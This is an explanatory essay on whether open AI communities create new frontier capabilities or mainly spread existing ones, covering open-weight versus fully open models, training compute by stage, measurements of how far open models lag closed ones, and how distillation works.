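# Whether Open Communities Advance Frontier AI or Mainly Spread It

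## What counts as an open community and what counts as an advance

Open AI development means building artificial intelligence in public by publishing some or all of the trained model, the code that trained it, and the data it learned from. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, hosted more than two million of them in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of five years of the site's download records. Many of these are adaptations of models that large developers trained first. People disagree about how much of this work spreads existing abilities and how much creates new ones.

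The answer affects how governments can manage dangerous capabilities. If open communities only spread what the large laboratories have already built, a system that can, say, break into computer networks appears first inside a few companies and reaches everyone else after a delay. In October 2026, *Data Insights* from the research institute Epoch AI put the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. During a delay like that, defenders can fix software, and regulators can test the closed models to see which capabilities will spread.

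If open communities originate capabilities, there may be no such interval, and rules that bind only the largest laboratories would miss the source of the danger. Even if the communities only spread capabilities, policy may overlook their influence. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that governments watch the biggest training runs and neglect the hobbyists and small groups who largely determine which models ordinary developers can use.

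### Who builds in the open

People use "open source AI" for at least four kinds of builder, whose resources differ enormously.

Hobbyists work alone or in loose online groups, mostly on models that others trained. For example, the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, released software in May 2026 for running a large Chinese model on a laptop.

Academic and non-profit groups often train models from scratch and publish the process. Marin, a project begun at Stanford, shares its code, data and methods along with the finished model. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) calls it an "open lab". When Marin began training a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in June 2025, its team was one full-time research engineer and a few doctoral students who also had other work. The model was the best open source model of its type on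 release, according to *Training Marin 32B* (2025) by Google, which makes the chips Marin used. EleutherAI, a non-profit, released the Pythia models for research on how a model's size affects its behaviour. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has far more money than the terms "academic" and "non-profit" suggest. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA awarded it a combined $152 million in August 2025, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*.

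Small firms also take part. Hugging Face trains the SmolLM models and publishes their data and code. The coding company Cursor is a less clear case. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that starts from the published parameters of Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor draws on open work and explains some of its methods, but it sells access to the model like any other vendor.

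The last group is open-weight companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They train large models with their own money and staff, then let anyone download the parameters. It makes sense to count them separately from the other three groups, which together make up the open community. A government can regulate a company that runs a large cluster of chips much as it regulates a closed laboratory, because the company has an address, investors and suppliers, but it has no comparable control over thousands of volunteers.

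Whether "open source" keeps up with the frontier, the highest capability any AI system has reached, depends heavily on whether it includes DeepSeek and Moonshot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes them because it treats any model with downloadable parameters as open. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, were closed and the next four were open. The best open model trailed the leader by three points. But Mozilla's comparisons with the closed leaders rely on models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

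Without these companies, open communities look much further behind. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size. He still thought the work was influential, as a group's work can be without leading the field on tests.

Download counts raise a similar problem. Longpre and colleagues found that, of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 33.8% were of models published by people with no listed affiliation. The largest single publisher, with 16.4%, was a community account that mostly repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. A download of a repackaged DeepSeek model can be credited to the repackager or to DeepSeek, and the researchers use both conventions. Crediting the repackager is fair when studying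 distribution, but DeepSeek should get the credit when the question is who created the capability.

### Open weights and fully open models

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates open-weight models, whose weights (parameters) anyone can download and run, from fully open models, which also come with their training data and code. Some models fall between the two. For example, NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

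The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, favors the stricter usage. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the necessary code, data and parameters. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with this standard in August 2026, and none included the required account of its data. Among the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined, the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

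Open weights are enough to pass on a capability, because users can run the model, train it further and build products on it. Other researchers need more than the weights to learn how the capability came about or to improve the process that produced it. Open-weight companies provide part of the missing information when they publish technical reports, but outsiders cannot check some important claims without the training data, including how much a model learned from another model's outputs.

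Training data can also help researchers check whether an apparent advance is real. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study that outside researchers could not have run on weights alone. They used Olmo 3's training data and partly trained versions to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models look more improved than they are.

### How a model is made

The stages of training a language model differ greatly in how much computing they need. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured each stage for Olmo 3, a fully open model family from Ai2. The table covers the final training of the family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training.

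| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Training on selected data and long documents | 52,555 | 4.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Preference optimization | 661 | under 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | 7.9% |

In pretraining, the model receives trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. After every batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

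Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses. People write some of these examples, and other models generate many. Preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of responses, making the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own attempts. In the version most relevant here, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. Accepted attempts earn a reward, and training makes similar attempts more frequent. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the model were idle about three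 quarters of the time while they waited for new attempts.

The share of reinforcement learning varies a lot between projects. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists only 5,000 GPU-hours for everything after pretraining and long-document training, out of 2.788 million. (That model learned its reasoning partly from DeepSeek-R1, whose own training the total leaves out.)

The proportions reverse for a group that starts from somebody else's base model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) adapted existing models to reason in Cantonese, using 1,697 GPU-hours for RLVR and 327 for all other training stages combined. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reported that in Cursor's far larger project, Composer 2.5, 85% of the computing budget went to Cursor's own reinforcement learning and other later training.

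The whole Cantonese effort used about 2,000 GPU-hours, excluding failed attempts, while the final training of Olmo 3's reasoning model used 1.2 million. Once someone has pretrained a model and released its weights, others can usefully adapt it with comparatively little compute. This is the main economic reason to expect a lot of diffusion from small groups.

The table leaves out another saving, which is that a group following a published recipe can skip much of the search that produced it. Morrison and colleagues found that final runs made up only 18% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that Ai2 used to train the Olmo 3 family. The other 82% went on experiments, failed runs and choosing settings. The compute needed to repeat a result is therefore a poor guide to how much the original work took.

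### Spreading a capability and advancing one

Diffusion makes an existing capability cheaper to use, more widely available or easier to adapt. A method advance is a new technique that lets developers reach a given capability with less computing power or data, or exceed that capability. A capability advance occurs when a system does something no earlier system could.

The last definition depends on how finely one describes a capability. Nearly every adapted model does something slightly new. If a team trains a small model to reason in Cantonese, it may well be the first model of its size to do so at a certain level. For questions about the frontier, however, it should be compared with the best system of any size and any owner. If a closed model could already do the task as well, the Cantonese model is diffusion, though it may be very valuable to Cantonese speakers.

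Advances in method and capability can also come from different places. A graduate student might invent a cheaper way to train models, and a large laboratory might use it to build a system the student could never afford. Looking only at who owns the best model would credit the laboratory's advance in capability but miss the student's advance in method.

One useful test of whether work counts as an advance is whether the frontier would have arrived later without it. If a closed laboratory reaches some level of skill in March and an open group matches it in July, the group's work is diffusion, because the laboratory would have got there in March anyway. But if the laboratory relied on a technique that volunteers had published in January, and would have needed until May without it, the volunteers brought the frontier forward by two months, even if they never trained a strong model themselves.

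The second date is hard to establish in practice because closed laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so the first published version of a technique may not be the first version. Even a real invention moves the frontier very little if somebody else would have had the same idea a few weeks later. Diffusion can also have slow, indirect effects, since students who learn on open models go on to work at the laboratories. The test is most reliable for specific techniques with a documented history of adoption, and much less reliable for claims about openness in general.

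*DwarfStar 4*, a program antirez released for laptops, is a convenient test case for these labels. It runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model whose 284 billion parameters would fill 568 gigabytes at 16 bits each, far more than a laptop's memory. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, and so less precisely. DwarfStar 4 cuts the largest group of parameters to roughly two bits each and leaves the more sensitive parts alone. The result takes 81 gigabytes and writes about 27 tokens a second on a MacBook with 128 gigabytes of memory, faster than most people read.

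This is diffusion, because a model that used to need a server now runs on an expensive laptop. It is not a capability advance, since compression at best preserves what DeepSeek's model could already do. Whether it is a method advance is harder to settle. Choosing which parameters to compress took skill, and if the recipe is new and works for other models, it is a small advance in how to run them. But it does not make training cheaper, and antirez credits the storage formats and much of the underlying knowledge to llama.cpp, an older volunteer project.

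DwarfStar 4 did not advance the frontier under the counterfactual test. Without it, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have come out on the same day with the same abilities, though laptop owners would have had to wait for another volunteer to write a program to run it. The project gained more from frontier AI than it contributed. antirez wrote the program in about a week with GPT 5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, and thought that pace would have been impossible without it.

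## The three main views and where they part

Most people agree that projects like DwarfStar 4 bring existing AI to more users, but they disagree about what else open communities do. Some think these communities do little else, because finding new capabilities takes far more computing power than they have. Others expect thousands of small contributors to invent more than the large laboratories. Nathan Lambert thinks open work drives the science of AI while the leading systems keep coming from closed companies.

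### Mainly a way of spreading AI

In economic terms, this view rests on how spending relates to performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as a function of what its developer spends on training compute. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same money buys more performance each year, and more developers can reach any given level. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the largest budgets also buy more than they did before. If everyone gets the same improvements, whoever spends most reaches each new capability first.

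A poorer developer can escape this only by using its compute more efficiently than the leaders do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assesses the chances for companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic. Such a company can invent better methods than its rivals, replicate methods they have found, or train on the outputs of their models. Only invention can put it ahead. The other two mainly help it catch up, though it then needs a smaller invention to take the lead.

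To narrow the gap, a technique also has to help poorer developers more than richer ones. If it makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold.

There is some reason to expect new ideas from companies with little compute, because they have to economize and they risk less money when they try something odd. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to cut the memory a model needs while running and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. But testing whether an idea works at scale also takes compute, and the leading companies can pay more for talent. Epoch AI puts junior research scientists' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI produced modern language models based on the transformer (the standard design), the scaling laws that relate compute to performance,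 and the first reasoning models. This record suggests that the discoveries needed a lot of compute but doesn't prove it, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Rich companies may just have hired the people who would have had the ideas anyway.

Some inventions also help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two such changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. A group with a small budget gains less from changes like these, and it may not notice that they matter.

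Replication can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. However, even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep improving meanwhile. The leaders can also copy others, especially rivals who publish.

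Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, most clearly favours developers with less money, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. If the accusations of widespread distillation hold up, open models are "largely hitchhiking" on the closed companies' spending, as the computer scientist Yoav Artzi puts it in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*.

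Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but doesn't rule it out. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models might let them compete, though reasoning models came from OpenAI.

Whether smaller developers seem to be catching up also depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose budget stays fixed with one whose spending grows exponentially. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the two eventually converge because both approach the maximum. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by only a fixed amount each time compute is squared.

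Their example is two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes, so a cheap model eventually works almost as well as the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, so keeps benefiting from larger models.

Scores can even converge while the delay grows. Suppose better chips and algorithms double the fixed-budget developer's effective compute each year, while the leader's quadruples. After four years, the fixed-budget developer has 16 times its starting compute, a level the leader reached after two. It is now two years behind and falling further behind, even if both score 99% on the original test.

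Epoch AI's argument is about companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, so applying it to volunteers is a further inference. That inference looks safe for training large systems, since the Cantonese project described earlier used roughly one four-thousandth of the compute that Ai2 put into the Olmo 3 family, and Ai2 is far from the frontier.

Epoch AI's argument about competition is much less safe to apply to invention. It compares one company with another, whereas the case for volunteers depends on their number. A method that volunteers publish can also advance the frontier even if everyone adopts it and the gap stays the same. So someone could accept Epoch AI's argument about competition and still think volunteers matter a great deal to progress.

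### A source of real advances

The best-known argument for open communities as inventors is a Google memo from the spring of 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in the newsletter SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Fortune (2023) identified the memo's writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google.

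Sernau was writing weeks after someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Hobbyists and academics had quickly trained it to follow instructions, shrunk it to run on a laptop, and added the ability to handle images. Sernau thought this fast progress would soon offset the size advantage of Google's and OpenAI's models.

The argument depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to adjust a trained model with fewer computing resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number. LoRA leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and BA has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

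Sernau estimated that such an update cost about $100 and took less than a day to train, so almost anyone with an idea could try it and share the result. Although each update has low rank, the sum of many need not, so in principle a long series of small updates can change a model as thoroughly as full retraining. Research groups worldwide would explore "breadth-first", trying many ideas a little way each, while a large laboratory could pursue only a few. Each time the laboratory trained a new giant model from scratch, it would discard the improvements people had made to the old one.

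Much of Sernau's evidence showed small models nearly matching ChatGPT in conversation. Vicuna cost $300 to train and learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Its makers used GPT-4 to judge the results, a method Sernau called suspect. In more than half of the comparisons between ChatGPT and another model, Koala, people preferred Koala or had no preference. These projects cost very little, but they started from Meta's model and aimed at something OpenAI's model could already do. The closest thing to a capability advance was LLaMA-Adapter, which, after an hour of training, set a record on a test of science questions with pictures.

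The memo's main predictions have fared badly. Sernau expected OpenAI to fall behind open alternatives unless it changed its stance, and doubted that people would pay for a restricted model when a comparable one was free. In June 2026, Interconnects still placed Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, and described users of coding agents paying a lot for the best models. The prediction about payment is strictly untested, though, because the free models never became comparable for that work.

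Sernau also named Meta as the clear winner, because volunteers were improving its model for free. Researchers have since moved from Meta's Llama models to Alibaba's Qwen, and Meta has wavered over whether to keep releasing its best work. A small update trained for Llama can't simply be added to Qwen, whose matrices have different shapes, so updates didn't accumulate on one base model over the long run. The strongest open models also got bigger. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Sernau thought the most useful work would happen in models with fewer than 20 billion, a limit that Kimi K3 exceeds 140-fold.

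Sernau was closer to right about small models. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters is arguably better than the original ChatGPT. That is remarkable diffusion in three years, and it came from a large company.

After DeepSeek-R1 appeared, Zemlin (2025), the head of the Linux Foundation, took up the memo's argument in *We Have No Moat*, saying that open developers could now match a new capability within about 24 hours. The main example was a Hugging Face tool that imitated OpenAI's Deep Research a day after OpenAI released it, though Zemlin conceded that the tool was not yet comparable. Another was a Stanford project that gave an existing model reasoning skills in 26 minutes of training. Both examples show how fast a capability can spread once somebody has demonstrated it.

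Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) describes a more direct route to new capability. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks with rules and a way of scoring attempts. The company runs a site where anyone can contribute them, and over 30 researchers and companies did so during a week of private testing. The company argues that open models can set the state of the art if enough people build environments in the open, and will fall further behind if the large laboratories buy them all. This division of labour is plausible, since a chemist or an accountant can write a good task without owning a cluster of chips. But somebody still has to pay for the training, and closed laboratories can use public environments too.

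Andrew Trask, who works on the open source project OpenMined, makes the boldest current claim in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*. He thinks networks of models have permanently overtaken any single model. Different models make different mistakes, so combining their answers cancels some of the errors. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. Real models share many errors, so the gain is usually smaller. Trask reports that a weighted combination of models correctly answered just over half the multiple-choice questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and beat the individual models.

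If a combination of models does something none of its members can, that is a capability advance. But Trask's leading examples combine closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A new closed model that beats the network can join it the same day, so the network always leads nearly by definition. The network also depends on the companies it is supposed to have overtaken. A reader of the essay asked what would happen if those companies banned such use, and suggested that they would if their survival depended on it.

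Others base their argument on the number of contributors, who need not own the best system. In *Open Source Wins*, David Cox of IBM Research points to Linux and to the wider pool of talent that open projects can draw on. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker disputes how much compute matters, citing models with 8 billion parameters that beat older ones with over 170 billion. Her examples weaken the link between size and performance, but they don't show that small groups lead, because Meta built one of the small models, Llama-3, and newer large models also benefit from better methods.

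The argument for parallel experiments now extends to AI agents. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits a model's training code, runs a short experiment and keeps the changes that help. The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found settings that Karpathy had got wrong. According to Fortune (2026), he told followers that the next step was to emulate a research community of agents. One night that month, 35 agents on a peer-to-peer network ran 333 experiments, according to VentureBeat.

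This revives Sernau's breadth-first search but removes part of its advantage. In 2023 the open community had more people than any laboratory. If agents run the experiments, a company with a hundred thousand chips can run more agents than volunteers can, and can use models it has not released. Epoch AI thinks agents will probably speed up AI research much more in the next few years, which could widen the gap between rich and poor developers.

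### A source of methods, without the leading systems

Lambert also doubts that open models will take the lead, but thinks that this is the wrong standard for judging them. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) describes open models as about six months behind closed ones, a gap that neither closes nor grows much. Open models make existing tasks cheap, while closed models keep making new tasks possible that people will pay for. In an interview with Turing Post, Lambert attributed the gap to the closed companies' ability to spend far more on computing and data. He admits that he expected a wider gap. It may be narrower because performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so each further increase in performance takes a multiple of the previous spending.

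The essay argues that the larger influence of open models is in research, where it is slower and harder to see. Academics need a model with available weights to test a new training method, and most pick the one that others already use. That used to be Llama and is now Qwen. Findings from this shared model can then improve the next generation of models, including those from companies that had no part in the research.

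Lambert's example of how long this can take is the hybrid model, which replaces part of the transformer's attention mechanism with an alternative that needs less computation. Researchers were excited about Mamba, one such alternative, about two and a half years before hybrids spread widely. In between, they had to adjust the design and prepare the supporting software. It is hard to say how much later hybrids would have arrived if any one contributor had been missing. Lambert infers the wider influence of open research mostly from this kind of history.

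James Landay says in Stanford HAI's article that nearly every major advance in the design of modern AI, including the transformer, came out of published research. Epoch AI uses the transformer as evidence that rich companies produce major advances. Both are right, because Google invented the transformer and then published it. The example shows the value of open publication, but it is little evidence of what volunteers can invent.

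Publication also saves money. Lambert (2026) notes in *How open model ecosystems compound* that most of a developer's computing goes into research, so when Chinese open-weight companies publish detailed reports on what worked, their peers can skip some experiments. Closed laboratories read the reports too, but gain less because they have often solved the same problems months earlier. By Epoch AI's standard, this makes the reports one of the few things that help poorer developers more than richer ones. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training, so the reports don't spare them most of the experimentation.

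Open language models benefit less from their users than open source software does. When a Linux user fixes a bug, the maintainers can accept the fix and every other user benefits. More users therefore mean a better program, and they share the cost of improving it. A user who fine-tunes a language model gets a separate set of parameters. Nobody has a dependable way to merge thousands of those sets into the original, and the developer will probably train a replacement within months anyway. As Lambert says, the developer still pays almost all the cost of improvement. Companies also tend to take open training tools and improve them privately. In May 2026, no fully open recipe yet existed for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, the design that most leading open models use.

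Lambert allows that open models could win, but this would take something like a hundredfold fall in training costs, or a way for people to train expert models separately and combine them. *What comes next with open models* adds that a breakthrough would have to stay hidden from the leading laboratories, which would otherwise use it themselves. Such secrecy would be difficult for a community that works in public. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* proposes that companies jointly fund open models to keep them near the frontier, an approach that relies on corporate money rather than volunteers.

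### What would settle the disagreement

The three views disagree on four points that evidence can help settle. One is how much of open models' ability comes from closed models. If most of it does, open developers should fall behind when closed labs restrict access to their best models or when copying gets harder. Interconnects expects copying to get harder because more of a model's skill now comes from training environments that outsiders never see. If open models kept pace anyway, the case for independent progress would be much stronger.

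A second disagreement is whether community training creates new ability. A fine-tuned model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably gives answers that the base model gave only some of the time. Sernau's hope that many small updates would overtake a giant model depends on a good deal of new ability. The diffusion view can explain many successful adaptations if they mostly improve reliability.

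The disagreement also depends on whether small experiments find methods that matter at scale. Karpathy's proposal for swarms of agents relies on small networks, which take less compute, as stand-ins for large ones. If the improvements carry over, a student or a volunteer can help advance the frontier without training a large model. But if the most valuable methods show their worth only in large runs, as the transformer partly did, small experiments will miss them however many people take part. Lambert's position depends on this question more than on anything else, since he already expects closed companies to build the leading systems.

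The last point of disagreement is whether groups without a large data centre can train at scale, for instance by connecting computers in many places. A community with good ideas still needs a very large training run to turn them into a frontier model. Pooled computing could let it do the run itself. Otherwise, the companies that can afford one will be the first to turn the community's best methods into new capabilities.

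## How closely open models follow the frontier, and how much of that is distillation

Open-weight models usually reach a given test score months after closed models do. Most 2026 estimates put this lag at two to ten months, depending on the test and the method. A short lag may mean that open developers worked out for themselves how to reach the same ability, or that they trained on the closed models' answers. In the second case, the lag mostly measures how fast they can copy.

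### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model, then count the days between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over several years. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score at least as well. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

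Measuring the lag at release understates how far behind open models are, because the lag then grows daily until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the new closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The lag since that date averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025.

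The size of the lag depends heavily on how "clearly better" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and treated an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before, so on scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But their uncertainty ranges overlap (148 to 159 for Kimi, 151 to 161 for Gemini), so the looser test can count them as level.

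Both methods cover only models that outsiders can test. If a closed lab has a stronger model that it hasn't released, open models are further behind the true frontier than these methods estimate.

Public benchmarks also tend to favour open models, perhaps because developers train them more on the published questions or similar ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to pass each score threshold after a closed model did, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Part of the difference may come from the testing itself, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.

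Estimates for particular skills vary too. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete about half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on a specialized version of the ECI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though some models' scores are based on only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests comparing the earlier GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks.

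| Skill | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|
| Length of task completed | about 4.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (GLM-5.2) | just under 7 months |
| Combined cybersecurity score (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture | about 7 months |

It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed there. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is narrowing generally. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1, and 4.8 months for agents, from Claude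 Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era.

The result rests on only three eras and depends on which model counts as the start of each. Also, by the time an open model catches up with the first model of an era, the leading model is a newer one. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. In the 17-benchmark comparison, which tracks successive leaders, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Together, these comparisons suggest a lag of several months, but they don't agree on a trend.

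### Companies and fully open models

All the open models in these estimates come from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon. None comes from the open community.

The lag of the best fully open models is almost certainly longer, though nobody seems to have measured it in the same way. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Lambert judged the Olmo models less favorably against others of similar size.

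The best small models are well behind the leaders. Mozilla reports that the best open model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while the best open model of any size was three points behind. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within about a year. If Olmo 3 is close to the best for its size, a year is a reasonable guess at its lag, though the lag is longer if Lambert is right. Olmo 3's training also included some distillation, so even a fully open model may owe part of its ability to other developers' models.

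### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a teacher model, a student model and a large set of questions. The developer sends each question to the teacher and records one or more answers. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check can remove wrong answers. In other subjects, the developer may use another model to grade the answers, or only remove duplicates and garbled text. The developer then trains the student on the questions and the remaining answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

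For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training tries to minimize this loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of an answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, about 1.02. If training raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32, and the student is much more likely to reproduce the teacher's answer.

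This formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so unless the developer has filtered out mistakes, the student learns them as readily as correct solutions.

In the original form of distillation, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, not only from the token that the teacher chose. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, each step of the answer adds −Σ q(v) log p(v) to the loss, summed over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities carry more information than a single written answer. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.35, the student can learn that both are reasonable, while a written answer contains only one of them. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide all these probabilities, so outsiders mostly train on written answers. Anyone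 who downloads an open-weight teacher can calculate the full set.

### What the DeepSeek-R1 students learned

In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released R1 along with several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. The smaller models in the table started as Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used about 4 billion for this training, from about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each.

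AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so 37 billion is the fairer figure to compare with the sizes of the student models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
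|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH, the easiest of the three tests for these models, but little more than a third on AIME. On GPQA Diamond it scores 33.8%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Science questions require a lot of stored knowledge, which a small model has less room for. The two smallest students began as Qwen models specialized in mathematics, so some of their performance on MATH probably comes from that earlier training rather than from distillation.

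None of the student models beat R1 on any of these tests, so by the definitions used here they count as diffusion. They were also unusually cheap to make. Volunteers soon assembled their own training sets from R1's answers and made more models in the same way.

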